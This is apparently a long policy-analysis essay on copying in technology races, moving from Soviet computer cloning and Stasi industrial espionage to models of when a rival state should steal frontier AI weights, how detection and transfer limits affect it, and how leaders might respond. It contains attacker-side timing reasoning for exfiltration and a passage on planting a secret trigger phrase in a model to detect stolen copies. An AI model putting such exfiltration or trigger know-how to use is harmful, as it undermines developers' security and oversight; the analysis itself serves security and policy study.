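| IBM 370 family | Appeared 1970–71 | First prototypes 1976 | 5 to 6 years |
| Main memory made of chips | 1971 | Soviet-built models, late 1980 | About 9 years |
| Computers in general use | Early 1970s | Late 1980s | About 15 years |

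The lag stayed at about six years when measured by first prototypes, as the model of continuous copying predicts, but it seemed to be growing when measured by complete systems. In the model, the lag normally grows somewhat between copies. IBM's two families were about six years apart, so a copier with no research of its own would start each round six or seven years behind and end it twelve or thirteen years behind. A fifteen-year lag is longer than that, so the CIA must have expected the copying delay itself to grow.

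Chips were probably the main reason Soviet computers lagged behind American ones. Soviet engineers tried to reproduce a set of Texas Instruments chips, and their first circuit diagrams were identical to the American ones. But the diagrams were of limited use without the factories to make the chips. The engineers had trouble manufacturing them and had to add a transistor to reach a comparable speed. The CIA judged that Soviet production methods resembled American ones of five to seven years earlier, which is close to the lag in finished computers.

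Published information could also mislead the people copying from it. American engineers had written enthusiastically about circuit boards with many layers, then lost interest because so many boards came out faulty. Soviet designers apparently didn't learn that the Americans had lost interest, and they gave one computer twelve-layer boards, while American designers rarely used more than four layers. Engineers seldom publish what has failed, so that knowledge is hard to copy.

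Western experts thought that the Soviet bloc took about as long to reproduce IBM's operating systems as IBM had taken to write them, even though a tape of software can be copied exactly. The CIA blamed the slow progress on many small differences in hardware, inexperience in testing large systems, and the low morale of young programmers who found the work tedious. One East German Ryad computer, the ES-1040, ran an unmodified IBM operating system without problems. But Hungarian engineers failed to run an IBM program on a different Ryad model, and IBM's lowest-level control code was almost useless on Soviet circuits because they ran at different speeds.

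### East German spying, measured report by report

East Germany's foreign intelligence service, part of the Stasi, logged every piece of scientific and technical information that its informants sent from the West. The log survived, so economists could compare the information received with how the industries that used it performed. Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, found that the spying significantly narrowed East Germany's productivity gap with West Germany. The details below come from their 2017 working paper of the same title, except where the published article gives a newer figure.

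The log contains 189,725 reports from 2,968 informants between 1968 and 1989. Half of the informants sent four reports or fewer, while the most prolific, at the East German embassy in Washington, sent 5,344. Glitz and Meyersson used the keywords the Stasi had attached to each report to match about 152,000 reports to 16 industrial sectors. Two thirds of these concerned computers and electronics.

They then estimated each sector's total factor productivity, which is how much it produces from a given amount of labour and equipment. The log gap, *g*, is the logarithm of West German productivity divided by East German productivity. For sector *j* and year *t*, their main equation is

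$$g_{j,t+3}-g_{j,t}=\rho\,s_{j,t}+\eta\,p_{j,t}-\theta\,g_{j,t}+\lambda_j+\pi_t+\varepsilon_{j,t}$$

Here *s* is the number of reports received in the previous three years per million euros of the sector's output, and *p* is the gap in patent applications, a rough measure of each side's own research. The terms λ and π account for whatever is constant about a sector or common to a year, and ε is what remains unexplained. The effect of spying is ρ, which was estimated at −0.049. If a sector had one standard deviation more reports (1.4 more per million euros), the gap therefore shrank by about 7% over the next three years, compared with what would otherwise have happened.

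The Stasi may have sent spies to sectors that were going to catch up anyway. To check, Glitz and Meyersson used only the variation in reports from informants already in place in 1970, and then only the variation from informants who stopped reporting. Both methods gave larger effects, of −0.066 and −0.121. They also tested whether the reports predicted West Germany's productivity gap with 18 other developed countries, which did not receive the material. The reports did not predict it, except marginally for Luxembourg.

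The term −θ*g* has the same form as the leak term in Gan's law. The estimate of θ is 0.589, so 41% of a sector's distance from its own resting gap remained after three years. That distance shrank by about 2.5% a month, compared with the 13% that Gan's law gives for AI with a six-month lag. The comparison is loose because factories change more slowly than software, and errors in measuring productivity would also make gaps seem to shrink.

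A stolen report helped most in sectors where East Germany was already close to West German productivity. The effect was about six times as large in the closest quarter of cases as in the third quarter, and Glitz and Meyersson could not distinguish it from zero in the quarter furthest behind. Engineers who were far behind probably could not use what they received. In Gan's leak law, a rival that is further behind always learns more from leaks, so the law may overstate how much a weak rival gains.

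From 1980 the Stasi graded many of its reports. Most of the graded reports received middle grades, and these had no clear effect. Only 2.8% received the top grade, but the estimated effect of a top-graded report was more than 70 times that of an average one. Some low-graded reports also seemed to help, so the grades or the estimates must be noisy. In a 2024 talk at the Hoover Institution, Milan Quentel, who works with Glitz on a newer study, said that the top 5% of spies had supplied around 60 to 70% of the high-value information. If AI secrets are similar, a steady leak rate is only an average, and a rival might learn almost nothing useful for a year and then catch up by months from one document.

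### How large the gap would have been without spying

By the working paper's measure, West German productivity was 189% higher than East German productivity in 1989, so East Germany produced about 35% as much from the same labour and equipment. The published article estimates that without spying this ratio would have been 13.3% lower, or about 30%. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) gives the same result as a gain, with productivity about 15% higher than it would have been without spying, and puts the return at roughly 10 billion euros a year. The estimated effect depends on the method, and the 2017 version put it at less than half as much.

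Electronics received by far the most reports, yet its productivity gap grew. West Germany's productivity in the sector was 376% higher than East Germany's in 1972 and 416% higher in 1989. The working paper estimates that it would have been 562% higher without spying.

These numbers help explain why historians and economists have judged the programme differently. Kristie Macrakis, a historian of the Stasi, argued that it failed, and according to OODA Loop she thought it stalled when East Germany tried to make advanced memory chips. Glitz and Meyersson called it a success. Macrakis compared East Germany with the West, while they compared it with an East Germany that had no spies, so both judgments can be true in electronics. The same distinction separated "the lead grows back" from "the theft stops mattering" in the single-theft model.

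### Whether copying weakened domestic research

East Germany's industrial spying probably reduced its patenting. Sectors that received more intelligence reports applied for fewer patents over the following three years. The working paper estimates that a typical increase in reports was associated with a drop equal to about half the average patenting rate, though the margin of error is wide.

Fewer patents need not mean a loss, since a country has little reason to invent what it can steal. Glitz and Meyersson simulated an East Germany without spies, both with and without a recovery in patenting. The recovery made up only about a quarter of the productivity lost by removing the spies. Patents may miss some of the skills that research builds, but on this evidence the spying added far more to productivity than the research it displaced would have. Even so, OODA Loop quotes Meyersson as calling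 the spying "not a strategy to become a world leader".

The Soviet computer industry is a less clear case. It was already far behind when it adopted IBM's design, so copying cannot have caused the original lag. Copying did limit its choices afterwards. The CIA expected the bloc to stay with IBM's design because it had spent heavily on factories, training and software that depended on that design. Kurchatov's team kept working on its own bomb designs while it built the American one, and tested a better bomb two years later.

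### From aircraft and computers to model weights

A stolen weights file is an exact copy, so the thief needs no new alloys, drawings or assembly lines to reproduce it. Stealing a model therefore avoids most of the work that delayed the Tu-4, which is why the earlier estimates for a stolen model are in months. The closest Cold War parallel is IBM's operating system, which ran unmodified on the early Ryad computer that most resembled IBM's.

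A copying delay of only a few months does not by itself mean a close race in AI. The Ryad designers were about one IBM generation behind. Anthropic releases a new model in its most capable line about every 2.4 months, so a rival that stays three to five months behind would be one or two models behind. However, a new IBM family was a much bigger step than a new model usually is.

Chips matter to an AI thief for some of the same reasons that uranium mattered to Kurchatov, but a shortage would slow the thief later. Kurchatov could not test a bomb until he had enough plutonium for one, whereas a thief needs few chips to make a first copy of a model. The Soviet computer industry is the more worrying precedent for a rival that depends on domestic chips, because a copier whose chip factories fall further behind may take longer to make each new copy.

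Copying a model's weights also teaches the copier less than copying the B-29 did. Goodman distinguishes a technology, the know-how to design and build something, from its products. Soviet factories had to acquire much of that know-how to copy the B-29, which is probably why Tupolev kept pace afterwards. But an engineer can run a stolen model without learning how to train one. *Selling the Russians the Rope?*, a study of technology exports to the Soviet Union, argues that what matters in the long run is whether the receiver can absorb a technology, spread it and build on it. By that standard, stealing code and research notes is more like copying the B-29 than stealing weights is.

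The evidence on domestic research applies only partly to AI. East German companies worked in a planned economy under a trade embargo and faced little competition, whereas Chinese AI developers compete with one another and so have more reason to keep doing research while they copy. A stolen AI model might also help to design its successor, which a copied bomber could not do, so the Cold War cases do not show what happens when the copy itself does research.

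## The copier's choice: strike once or keep access

A rival that can read a leading developer's files risks losing that access if it copies the model weights, because copying such a large file may expose the break-in and the developer may then shut the rival out. The rival therefore has to decide whether to take a finished model, and when, or to leave the weights alone and keep reading.

In *AI 2027*, Chinese planners face this choice in mid-2026. Their spies already collect algorithmic secrets continuously, and the planners think they could steal the weights too, "but perhaps only once". They can take Agent-1 now, or wait for a better model and risk the developer's security becoming too strong for them. They wait about eight months and take Agent-2. The developer detects the theft, and the White House sends military and intelligence staff to prevent another. Russia also wants the model but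 waits too long and gets nothing.

Banerjee suggests that thieves might have only one chance because developers would tighten security after a theft. But he wouldn't be surprised if they had many, because security is hard.

### When waiting pays

Suppose the value of the best model within reach grows by a share *g* each month. Each month the rival also loses its access with probability *h*, for instance because a routine software update closes the hole. A rival that waits a month has a chance of 1 − *h* of taking a model worth 1 + *g* times as much. On average, waiting pays if

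$$(1+g)(1-h) > 1$$

For small numbers this is nearly the same as *g* > *h*.

If *g* is 10% and *h* is 4% (both invented figures), then after six months the best model is worth 77% more and the rival has a 78% chance of still having access to it. Waiting six months raises the expected value by 39% compared with striking at once. If *h* is 12%, the chance of still having access falls to 46%, and waiting six months lowers the expected value by 18%. The rule is based only on averages, so a government that badly wants at least one copy should strike earlier than the rule implies.

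If *g* were constant and above *h*, the rival would wait forever. In the single-theft model, however, *g* falls over time. A theft *s* months from now permanently shortens the lag by *L*<sub>0</sub> + (1 − *r*)*s* − *A* − *rd* months. Each month of waiting adds 1 − *r* months to this reduction, so the percentage gain shrinks as the reduction grows. The table uses the earlier example (*L*<sub>0</sub> = 7, *A* = 1, *d* = 2) and a 4% monthly risk of losing access.

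| Relative pace, *r* | Saving from striking now | Added by each month of waiting | *g* at first | Best time to strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5.6 months | 0.8 months | 14% | About month 18 |
| 0.5 | 5 months | 0.5 months | 10% | About month 15 |
| 0.85 | 4.3 months | 0.15 months | 3.5% | Now |

A rival that nearly keeps pace has little reason to wait, because copying next year's model would help it only slightly more than copying today's. A slow rival gains more by waiting, but at a monthly risk of 12%, even the slowest rival in the table should strike within about a month. Striking sooner also gives the rival more time to use the copy, a benefit the table leaves out.

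### Faster progress and announced upgrades

Acceleration raises *g*. In *AI 2027*, Agent-1 speeds up algorithmic research by about 50% and Agent-2 by 200%. If the planners value a theft by the speed it adds, its value quadruples in eight months, or grows by 19% a month. Waiting for Agent-2 is then the better choice as long as the monthly risk of losing access is below about 16%.

The result is similar under Gan's accelerating equations. A theft at the start shortened the rival's final lag by only 0.2 months, while a theft in month 15 shortened it by 2.4 months. For a rival that cares only about its final position, the later theft is better unless the monthly risk exceeds roughly 15%.

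A planned security upgrade gives the rival a reason to strike sooner. Suppose the leader announces new protections that start in three months, and the rival thinks there is a 60% chance they will shut it out. To justify waiting past that date, the best model would have to become two and a half times as valuable almost overnight. The rival should strike early enough to finish moving the file before the upgrade.

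Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expects security to improve as models become more capable. In *DeepSeek's success isn't much of an update on a smaller US-China gap*, he predicts that a model able to speed up AI research labour tenfold would be easy to steal. One that outperforms top human experts would probably be stolen too, but he expects security to be good enough to prevent theft by the time AI is far beyond human level. If he is right, a thief could wait and still steal a model capable of replacing human researchers, but would probably get nothing if it waited for one far beyond human level.

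Some old figures suggest how large *h* might be. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) cites research showing that, over three years, other people independently rediscovered only 3 to 5% of flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers. If rediscovery were the only danger, *h* would be about 0.1% a month. Attacks that used previously unknown flaws lasted 312 days on average, which corresponds to a monthly risk of about 10% once an attack is under way.

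Both figures predate AI tools that search for flaws. Axelrod and Iliev expected more searching to shorten each flaw's life and lead attackers to use flaws sooner. The first figure is therefore probably much too low today.

### Loud thefts and quiet reading

Axelrod and Iliev's own model separates two properties of a way into someone's computers. Persistence, *P*, is the chance that it will still work next year if nobody uses it. Stealth, *S*, is the chance that it will still work if somebody does. The attacker knows what is at stake this year but not what will be at stake later, and has to choose a threshold above which to act. If the stakes reach the threshold with probability *q* and the average gain is then *G*, the way in is worth

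$$V=\frac{qG}{(1-wP)+qw(P-S)}$$

Here *w* is the value today of a dollar next year, which they set at 0.9.

They illustrate this with a die roll that sets the stakes each year. At a persistence of 0.8 and a stealth of 0.1, the attacker does best to act only on a roll of three or more. At a stealth of 0.7, it should act on every roll, since it will probably keep its access afterward. Waiting is more worthwhile when persistence is high and stealth is low.

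Copying several terabytes of weights is probably not very stealthy, so the thief should be choosy about when to do it. Reading a few documents is much stealthier, so a spy who can do it has little reason to wait. The stakes in AI also tend to rise over time, unlike those set by the die, which makes waiting to steal weights more attractive than the model implies.

Axelrod and Iliev think China acted too soon when it halted rare-earth exports to Japan in 2010, and that it should have waited for a more important dispute. China supplied 97% of world exports and could have kept that leverage for years. It used the leverage to free a detained fishing captain, and Japan, the United States and others then invested in production elsewhere.

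Paulson and Griffin's *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict* offers an alternative model, partly because some of these quantities are hard to measure. The same is true of *g* and *h*. A spy agency might guess at *h* from experience, but outsiders have almost no basis for an estimate.

### How many copies a rival can expect

Now suppose the rival steals every new model for as long as it can. The leader notices each theft with probability *p*, and noticing one ends the access. The first theft always happens, the second happens only if the first went unnoticed, and so on, so the expected number of copies is

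$$1+(1-p)+(1-p)^2+\dots=\frac{1}{p}$$

This assumes that the theft that exposes the rival still succeeds, as in AI 2027. If the leader stops the transfer halfway, the rival gets one fewer copy. The last column of the table adds a 4% monthly risk that the rival loses access for other reasons, with a new model every 2.4 months.

| Chance that the leader notices a theft | Expected copies | Chance of at least two copies | Expected copies with the added monthly risk |
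|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1 | 10% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 2 | 50% | 1.8 |
| 20% | 5 | 80% | 3.6 |
| 1% | 100 | 99% | 9.8 |

Continuous copying of weights for several years therefore requires thefts that the leader almost never notices and a way in that survives everything else.

Insights are a more plausible target for this kind of copying. The East German log gives a rough idea of how low *p* can be. Its informants sent about 64 reports each, so even if the West had eventually caught every informant, *p* would have been one detection per 64 reports, or 1.6%, and the true figure must have been lower. Catching one informant also left the others in place. Similarly, a developer that catches one disloyal employee has not necessarily stopped the rest, whereas it can closely watch the limited number of servers that hold the weights.

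The longer a theft takes, the more likely the defender is to interrupt it. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) treats preventing a break-in and limiting how long it lasts as separate defenses, and models the second as a repair rate. If repairs take two months on average and are equally likely to happen at any moment, a thief has a 61% chance of completing a one-month transfer and a 5% chance of completing a six-month one. A spy who needs ten minutes to copy a design document will almost always finish.

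Nobody can estimate *p* for weights from past cases because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft as of December 2025.

The evidence about how easily a state could get in is better. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security reviews that placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 of RAND's five levels (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Level 3 should stop criminal groups but not skilled government hackers. Anthropic objected that RAND had assessed the company without access to its internal systems. But Anthropic's own August risk report put state attackers who use chains of unknown flaws outside the scope of its safeguards.

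At that level of security, a state that loses one way in may well find another. If the probability that it gets back in before the next model is *b*, the expected number of copies rises to 1/(*p*(1 − *b*)). Even if the leader notices 90% of thefts, a state with a 50% chance of getting back in time can expect 2.2 copies.

### A theft that cuts off the leaks

The leader may respond to a theft by tightening security everywhere, which would also slow the leak of insights. In the earlier example from Gan's model, a rival six months behind steals a brand-new AI model and runs it the same day. Suppose the leader's response then permanently halves the leak rate (an invented figure).

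| Months after the theft | Lag with no theft | Lag if leaks continue as before | Lag if the leak rate halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 6 | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| 12 | 6 | 4.8 | 6.6 |
| 24 | 6 | 5.8 | 9.6 |

After about ten and a half months, a rival that stole the weights is further behind than if it had stolen nothing. A rival should therefore take the weights and accept the loss of its spies if it expects AI to transform research within a few months, but quiet access is worth more if the contest could last many years.

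### Whether the AI 2027 thief would stop at one

A reader of the scenario thought it naive to assume that China could steal weights only once or twice, since a rival could also distil models from their outputs. The fictional company keeps Agent-2 in-house, so a rival would need an insider's account to distil it, but China has plenty of insiders in the scenario.

Romeo Dean, who wrote the scenario's security forecast, agreed that China might well steal Agent-3 or Agent-4 too and called the decision a toss-up. He settled on a single theft for two main reasons. First, the company and the US government could quickly and cheaply make a second theft much harder and slower to prepare. Second, China is only two or three months behind through 2027, so another theft would gain it too little to justify the extra effort.

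The second reason is weaker than it looks. With a two-month copying delay and half the leader's compute (*r* = 0.71), the single-theft formula gives a saving of only 0.6 to 1.6 months. But the scenario's leader reaches a research multiplier of 25 by August. At that speed, 0.6 months brings as much algorithmic progress as about 15 months at human pace, and a government might think that worth a great deal of effort.

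Greenblatt, who had commented on the scenario before its release, guessed that China would steal again. The fictional company protects Agent-3 mainly with upload limits, which would make stealing the model's ten-terabyte file take more than three months. He had become less optimistic about such limits because developers seemed to be moving towards smaller models with more reinforcement learning, and stronger compression looked possible. He expected China to get at least what the later training had added to Agent-3 or Agent-4, and probably the full weights. He still thought a single theft was plausible, but less likely. He noted that the story has only three main models before December 2027, when security becomes quite good, so even two thefts would cover most of them.

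Later evidence mostly supports Greenblatt. At the scenario's rate of ten terabytes in three months, Kimi K3's file would take 25 days to move, or about three days if a thief could compress it eightfold. A real company could set a tighter transfer limit for a smaller file, but the reported security reviews give little reason to assume a state would get only one chance.

About 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out the decisions of governments and companies, also informed *AI 2027*. Such games can reveal options a forecaster would have missed, but they are a poor guide to how often a real government would steal, because a player who gets caught loses no agents and faces no sanctions.

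### Penalties, and rivals that don't want to lead

A thief may also have to pay for getting caught. In the scenario, the United States answers with cyberattacks and both countries move forces around Taiwan. Let *K* be the expected penalty, meaning its cost multiplied by the chance of detection, and assume that it is the same whichever model the rival takes. Waiting then pays if, approximately,

$$g > h\left(1-\frac{K}{V}\right)$$

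where *V* is now the value of the model. If the penalty is worth half as much as the model, a rival facing a 12% monthly risk should wait whenever *g* exceeds 6%. The earlier example with *g* = 10% and *h* = 12% therefore switches from striking to waiting. When the price of discovery is fixed, the thief should hold out for something worth the price.

Past penalties for spying have been bearable. Axelrod and Iliev recount that American targets often detected Chinese industrial espionage, which caused so much hostility that in 2013 President Obama's national security adviser called cyber security "key to the future" of relations between the two countries. The distillation campaigns suggest that copying was still worthwhile despite this hostility.

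Trade restrictions could hurt the thief more, especially if it depends on imported chips. But they also hurt the country that imposes them, and would do so even more if China carried out the countermeasures it threatened in September. A rival that expects Washington to hesitate will estimate a lower *K*.

Keeping the theft secret also limits what the rival can do with the copy. Banerjee describes how a developer could train a model to respond in a particular way to a secret phrase and then try the phrase on any suspicious public service. This test could expose a company that sells access to the copy, but not an intelligence agency that uses it only internally.

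Some rivals may not want to reach the frontier. A company that sells cheap models a few months behind the best ones can build on open-weight models, published papers and distillation. Frontier weights would add little to that business, and the company could lose its foreign customers and chip supply if it stole them. If *K* is larger than *V*, the company should never strike, however easy the theft would be.

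## How being copied changes the leader's incentives

If a rival copies everything, the leader's lead in months depends on how long each copy takes and hardly at all on how fast the leader works. Suppose a rival does no research of its own and gets each advance working four months after the leader makes it. At its ordinary pace, the leader needs 24 months to reach the level of ability it wants. The table compares carrying on as before with four possible responses. Four months is the middle estimate given earlier for a small team, and the other numbers are invented.

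| Leader's response | Pace | Copying delay | Leader reaches the level | Rival reaches it | Lead | Capability gap, in months of ordinary work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 | 4 months | Month 24 | Month 28 | 4 months | 4 |
| Invest less | 0.75 | 4 months | Month 32 | Month 36 | 4 months | 3 |
| Race harder | 2 | 4 months | Month 12 | Month 16 | 4 months | 8 |
| Tighten security | 0.8 | 8 months | Month 30 | Month 38 | 8 months | 6.4 |
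| Hold each model back for three months | 1 | 7 months | Month 24 | Month 31 | 7 months | 7 |

If the leader races, the capability gap doubles, but the rival also reaches the target a year sooner. At any speed, the leader's lead in months grows only if there is a longer delay before the rival copies it.

Much the same is true if insights leak gradually. At the earlier leak rate of 13% a month, doubling the leader's pace would raise the rival's resting lag from 6 months to only 6.8, and the lag would never exceed about 7.5 months no matter how fast the leader went. Halving the leak rate instead would raise the lag from 6 months to 12.

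Whether a leader should care more about its lead in months or its lead in ability depends on what it wants the lead for. Negotiating a treaty or getting millions of people to install a software update takes calendar time. Other work goes faster with better AI. The makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month with Mythos Preview than in all of 2025, according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China. Racing helps with that sort of work but doesn't add time to negotiate a treaty.

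### Investing less

The economist Kenneth Arrow argued in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) that companies spend too little on research when others can use the results without paying. As an invented example, suppose a model costs 1 billion dollars to build and sells for twelve months, earning 100 million dollars a month until a rival has a copy and 40 million a month afterwards. Without copying, the developer makes 200 million dollars in profit. If a copy appears after four months, the developer loses 280 million. It needs nearly nine months without a copy to break even.

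Inventors of ordinary products have had some protection because imitation takes time and money. *Imitation Costs and Patents* (Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner, 1981) studied 48 new products and found that imitating one took about 70% as long as developing it and cost about 65% as much. A thief who takes a model's weights skips the training altogether, so Arrow's argument that copying weakens the incentive to invent should apply more strongly to AI.

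A US developer that cut its spending would fall behind its American competitors whether or not anyone in China copied it. Developers have sped up. By Segreto's count, Anthropic released flagship models about four times as often in the first half of 2026 as in 2024, while Chinese companies were distilling its models.

Copying can also leave the original inventor better off when each invention builds on earlier ones, because imitators add ideas of their own. Bessen and Maskin (2009) showed this with a mathematical model in *Sequential Innovation, Patents, and Imitation*. US developers already get some of this benefit, because they can read the methods that DeepSeek publishes.

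### Racing harder

Other economic research predicts that copying will make the leader innovate faster. *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom, Blundell and colleagues, 2005) found that British companies patented most at intermediate levels of competition. The paper's explanation is that companies with similar technology innovate to get ahead of each other, while those far behind may see little to gain from innovating. Copying keeps the rival close, so it should increase the leader's incentive to pull ahead.

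Racing also makes commercial sense. Customers pay for more capable models, and a leader that doubles its pace doubles the capability gap between its best model and the best copy.

The main objection to racing is that it makes whatever the leader fears from its rival happen sooner. In the table, a rival that would have reached a dangerous level in month 28 reaches it in month 16, and the leader still has only four months to prepare. The leader also has half as long to test its own models before they reach that level. The objection is weaker when the rival has strong research of its own, because it might overtake a leader that didn't hurry.

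### Spending on security and secrecy

In the table, better security doubles the delay and slows the leader by a fifth. The capability gap still grows because the longer delay outweighs the slower pace. With a doubled delay, the gap would shrink only if security cut the leader's speed by more than half.

Nobody has published a good measurement of how much security slows AI research, so the 20% is a guess. The slowdown could come from researchers waiting for permission to see code, or from teams repeating each other's failed experiments because they cannot share results.

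A company competing with other US developers has a good reason to resist slowing down for security. If it works a fifth more slowly for two years, it loses almost five months to an American competitor that did nothing about security. The copier can then turn to that competitor, as Z.ai did when Anthropic's safeguards spoiled its attempt at distillation. A company that improves security on its own therefore bears the full delay but may add little to the US lead. This is an argument for a common standard that binds every leading developer.

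Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check a developer's safety. A METR employee writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the group collected information from developers for a report on the risk of losing control of AI. The developers could redact what they shared, and for months only a few METR employees could see and discuss all of it. When those employees could talk to others, new considerations quickly came up.

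OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October shows how the two aims can conflict. The company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information, which the researchers dispute. One of them told the Associated Press that the complaint was about how he had communicated with METR.

### Holding models back

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026 and gave it to selected partners, according to CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Its stated concern was the model's hacking ability, not copying. But holding a model back also lengthens the lead over rivals that can copy only released models, because they have to wait as long as ordinary customers do. It does not protect against a thief inside the company's network.

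A developer that delays releasing a model loses sales, and the delay protects the US lead only if other companies hold back equally good models. During the delay, the company's own staff use better AI than everyone else. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay otherwise critical of the AI Futures Project's proposals, supports the project's recommendation to limit this gap, partly because doing so would help people outside the companies understand AI better.

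### Whether a copied leader can afford to pause

A leader might want to pause improving its models to work on making them safe. One view is that a leader whose work gets copied has no lead to use for this. If a rival copies weights with a four-month delay, it catches up four months after the leader stops. The opposing view is that a rival that depends on the leader slows down when the leader does, because it runs out of things to learn.

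*Agreements Have a Clock* gives a formula for the second case. If the capability gap is *G*<sub>0</sub> when the leader halts, the rival's own research adds *a* a month and leaks close a share δ of the gap each month, then the catch-up time is

$$T^* = \frac{1}{\delta}\ln\!\left(1+\frac{\delta G_0}{a}\right)$$

This comes to twelve months for a rival that is six months behind and makes a fifth of its progress through its own research. The table compares that halt with a halt against a rival that makes the same progress entirely through its own research. Gaps are in months of the leader's ordinary work.

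| Months since the leader halted | Gap, rival that depends on leaks | That rival's pace | Gap, self-reliant rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.67 | 3 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.7 | 0.30 | Rival 3 ahead |
| 12 | 0 | 0.20 | Rival 6 ahead |

A six-month lead can therefore allow a twelve-month halt. The table illustrates this but isn't evidence for it, because Gan chose the leak rate to produce a catch-up time of twelve months.

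In this model, the leader can also regain the lead it loses by pausing. If it restarts after six months at its old pace, the gap grows from 1.9 to 4.1 within six months and to 5.2 within a year. Against a rival that advanced at the same pace without copying, the leader would never regain the lost six months.

A leader could slow down instead of stopping. In the leak model, the rival never overtakes as long as the leader moves at least as fast as the rival's own research, which is a fifth of the leader's ordinary speed. But slowing down shrinks the lead, which shortens any later halt the leader could make without being overtaken. At half speed, the gap would settle at 2.2 months of work at the leader's ordinary speed, and the rival could then close it in about seven months if the leader stopped.

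With Gan's accelerating equations, the leader can slow down even more. At full speed it spends half its compute on making models more capable, but 0.86% would be enough to stay ahead. If it spends 0.5%, the rival overtakes it after about 20 months. These shares are low because the calibration assumes the rival's own research is very weak, which probably understates the strength of China's research.

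### When a long halt fails

The twelve-month figure depends on the rival learning slowly and doing little research. A rival that does more of its own research or steals weights catches up sooner. If copying the weights takes four months, then by month 4 the thief has everything the leader built, and its own research then puts it ahead. A leader planning a long halt would therefore need to protect its weights well, even if some of its insights kept leaking.

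The halt must also cover every developer ahead of the rival. If only one US company stopped, China could keep learning from the others, and the company that stopped would fall behind them.

Even a successful halt may not make the world much safer. In Gan's scenario, a race at full speed has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, and a twelve-month pause that the leader spends on safety research lowers that chance to 29%. These figures assume that the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other's AI, for example by intervening. If the rival's AI stays dangerous until the rival finishes too, the pause lowers the chance only from 99% to 94%. All four percentages depend on assumed inputs, so the comparison between the two cases is more informative than any single figure.

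Slowing down late can even raise the risk. One rule in the paper slows the leader whenever its monthly risk would exceed a ceiling. This lowers the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe from 75% to 65%. But the rule slows the leader most when AI is most capable and dangerous, which gives the reckless rival time to catch up, and the combined risk rises from 80% to 97%.

Better security makes a pause more useful. Halving the leak rate would let the leader pause for 15 months instead of 12, and the combined risk would fall from 29% to 18%. In the simpler model, a small percentage cut to the leak rate adds as much catch-up time as the same cut to the rival's own research, about 0.6 months for a 10% cut.

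### Anthropic's case for a longer lead

In its May paper, Anthropic proposed that the United States and its allies act on their own to protect their lead. Their governments would stop chip smuggling, end Chinese companies' use of restricted chips in foreign data centres, tighten controls on chipmaking equipment and deter distillation. Anthropic thinks this might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028.

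The paper describes two scenarios for that year. In the first, the US lead is that long and growing. An American company releases a much better model, and China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use the time to set rules for AI. In the second, governments have done little, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China gains ground by adopting AI faster at home and selling it more cheaply abroad.

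Anthropic also argues that a close race makes AI less safe, because companies would release models without careful testing and governments would hesitate to regulate. The paper adds that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025.

The leak model gives a rough idea of how hard the target is to meet. Suppose China was six months behind in May 2026 and the new measures took full effect immediately.

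| Change in May 2026 | China's lag at the start of 2028 |
|---|---|
| Leak rate halves | 10.4 months |
| Leak rate halves, and so does China's own research | 11.5 months |
| Leak rate falls to a quarter | 14.7 months |
| Leaks stop completely | 21.9 months |

Reaching the lower end of Anthropic's range would require a large reduction in leaks, and even stopping them completely would leave the lead about two months short of the upper end. The leak rate includes published papers and employees who change jobs, and the paper's proposals would barely affect either.

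Chip controls might do more than the table suggests. Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cites a study in which tighter controls leave the United States with about eleven times as much compute as China's AI sector. Under the square-root rule from the earlier models, a rival with an eleventh of the compute would work at 30% of the leader's pace. If nothing leaked, a six-month lead would then double in less than nine months.

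Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, criticized the paper in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He noted that Anthropic's chief executive had predicted transformative AI for 2026 or 2027 in an earlier essay, and that the date had since moved to 2028. Electricity and other general-purpose technologies took decades to change economies and armies, so he doubts that two years will decide the contest. If AI's main effects come after ten years or more, the drawbacks of chip controls also matter more, because China would have time to build its own chip industry.

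A reader replied that Ding hardly considered AI that improves itself. Later forecasts support the reader's view on the speed of AI research, because the AI Futures Project's forecasters now expect AI to be able to replace a company's human researchers in 2027. The forecasts are less informative about Ding's main point, which was how quickly armies and businesses will put such AI to use.

Ding also wasn't convinced that a large US lead would be safer. He cited a theoretical study by Armstrong and colleagues in which adding competing teams sometimes reduces the danger. A longer lead gives developers the chance to be careful, but they also compete with one another, and Anthropic's paper doesn't explain what would make them use the extra months for safety.

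### Plan A: an agreement with open research

In July, the AI Futures Project proposed nearly the opposite. *AI 2040: Plan A* describes a future in which the United States and China agree to develop AI slowly and together. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the project, the two countries control the supply of new AI chips, track down about 98.5% of existing ones and move them to data centres that both can inspect. They raise a shared limit on AI ability at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they pause development at about the level of the best human experts, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040.

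Plan A keeps the weights secret but publishes nearly all research. According to the *AI 2040 transparency plan*, anyone could see the code and experimental results and could pay to run experiments. The plan would limit uploads to about one megabyte a second to protect the weights. A file the size of Kimi K3's weights could still leave at that speed in about a month, so the limit would work only for much larger models or with close checks on outgoing data.

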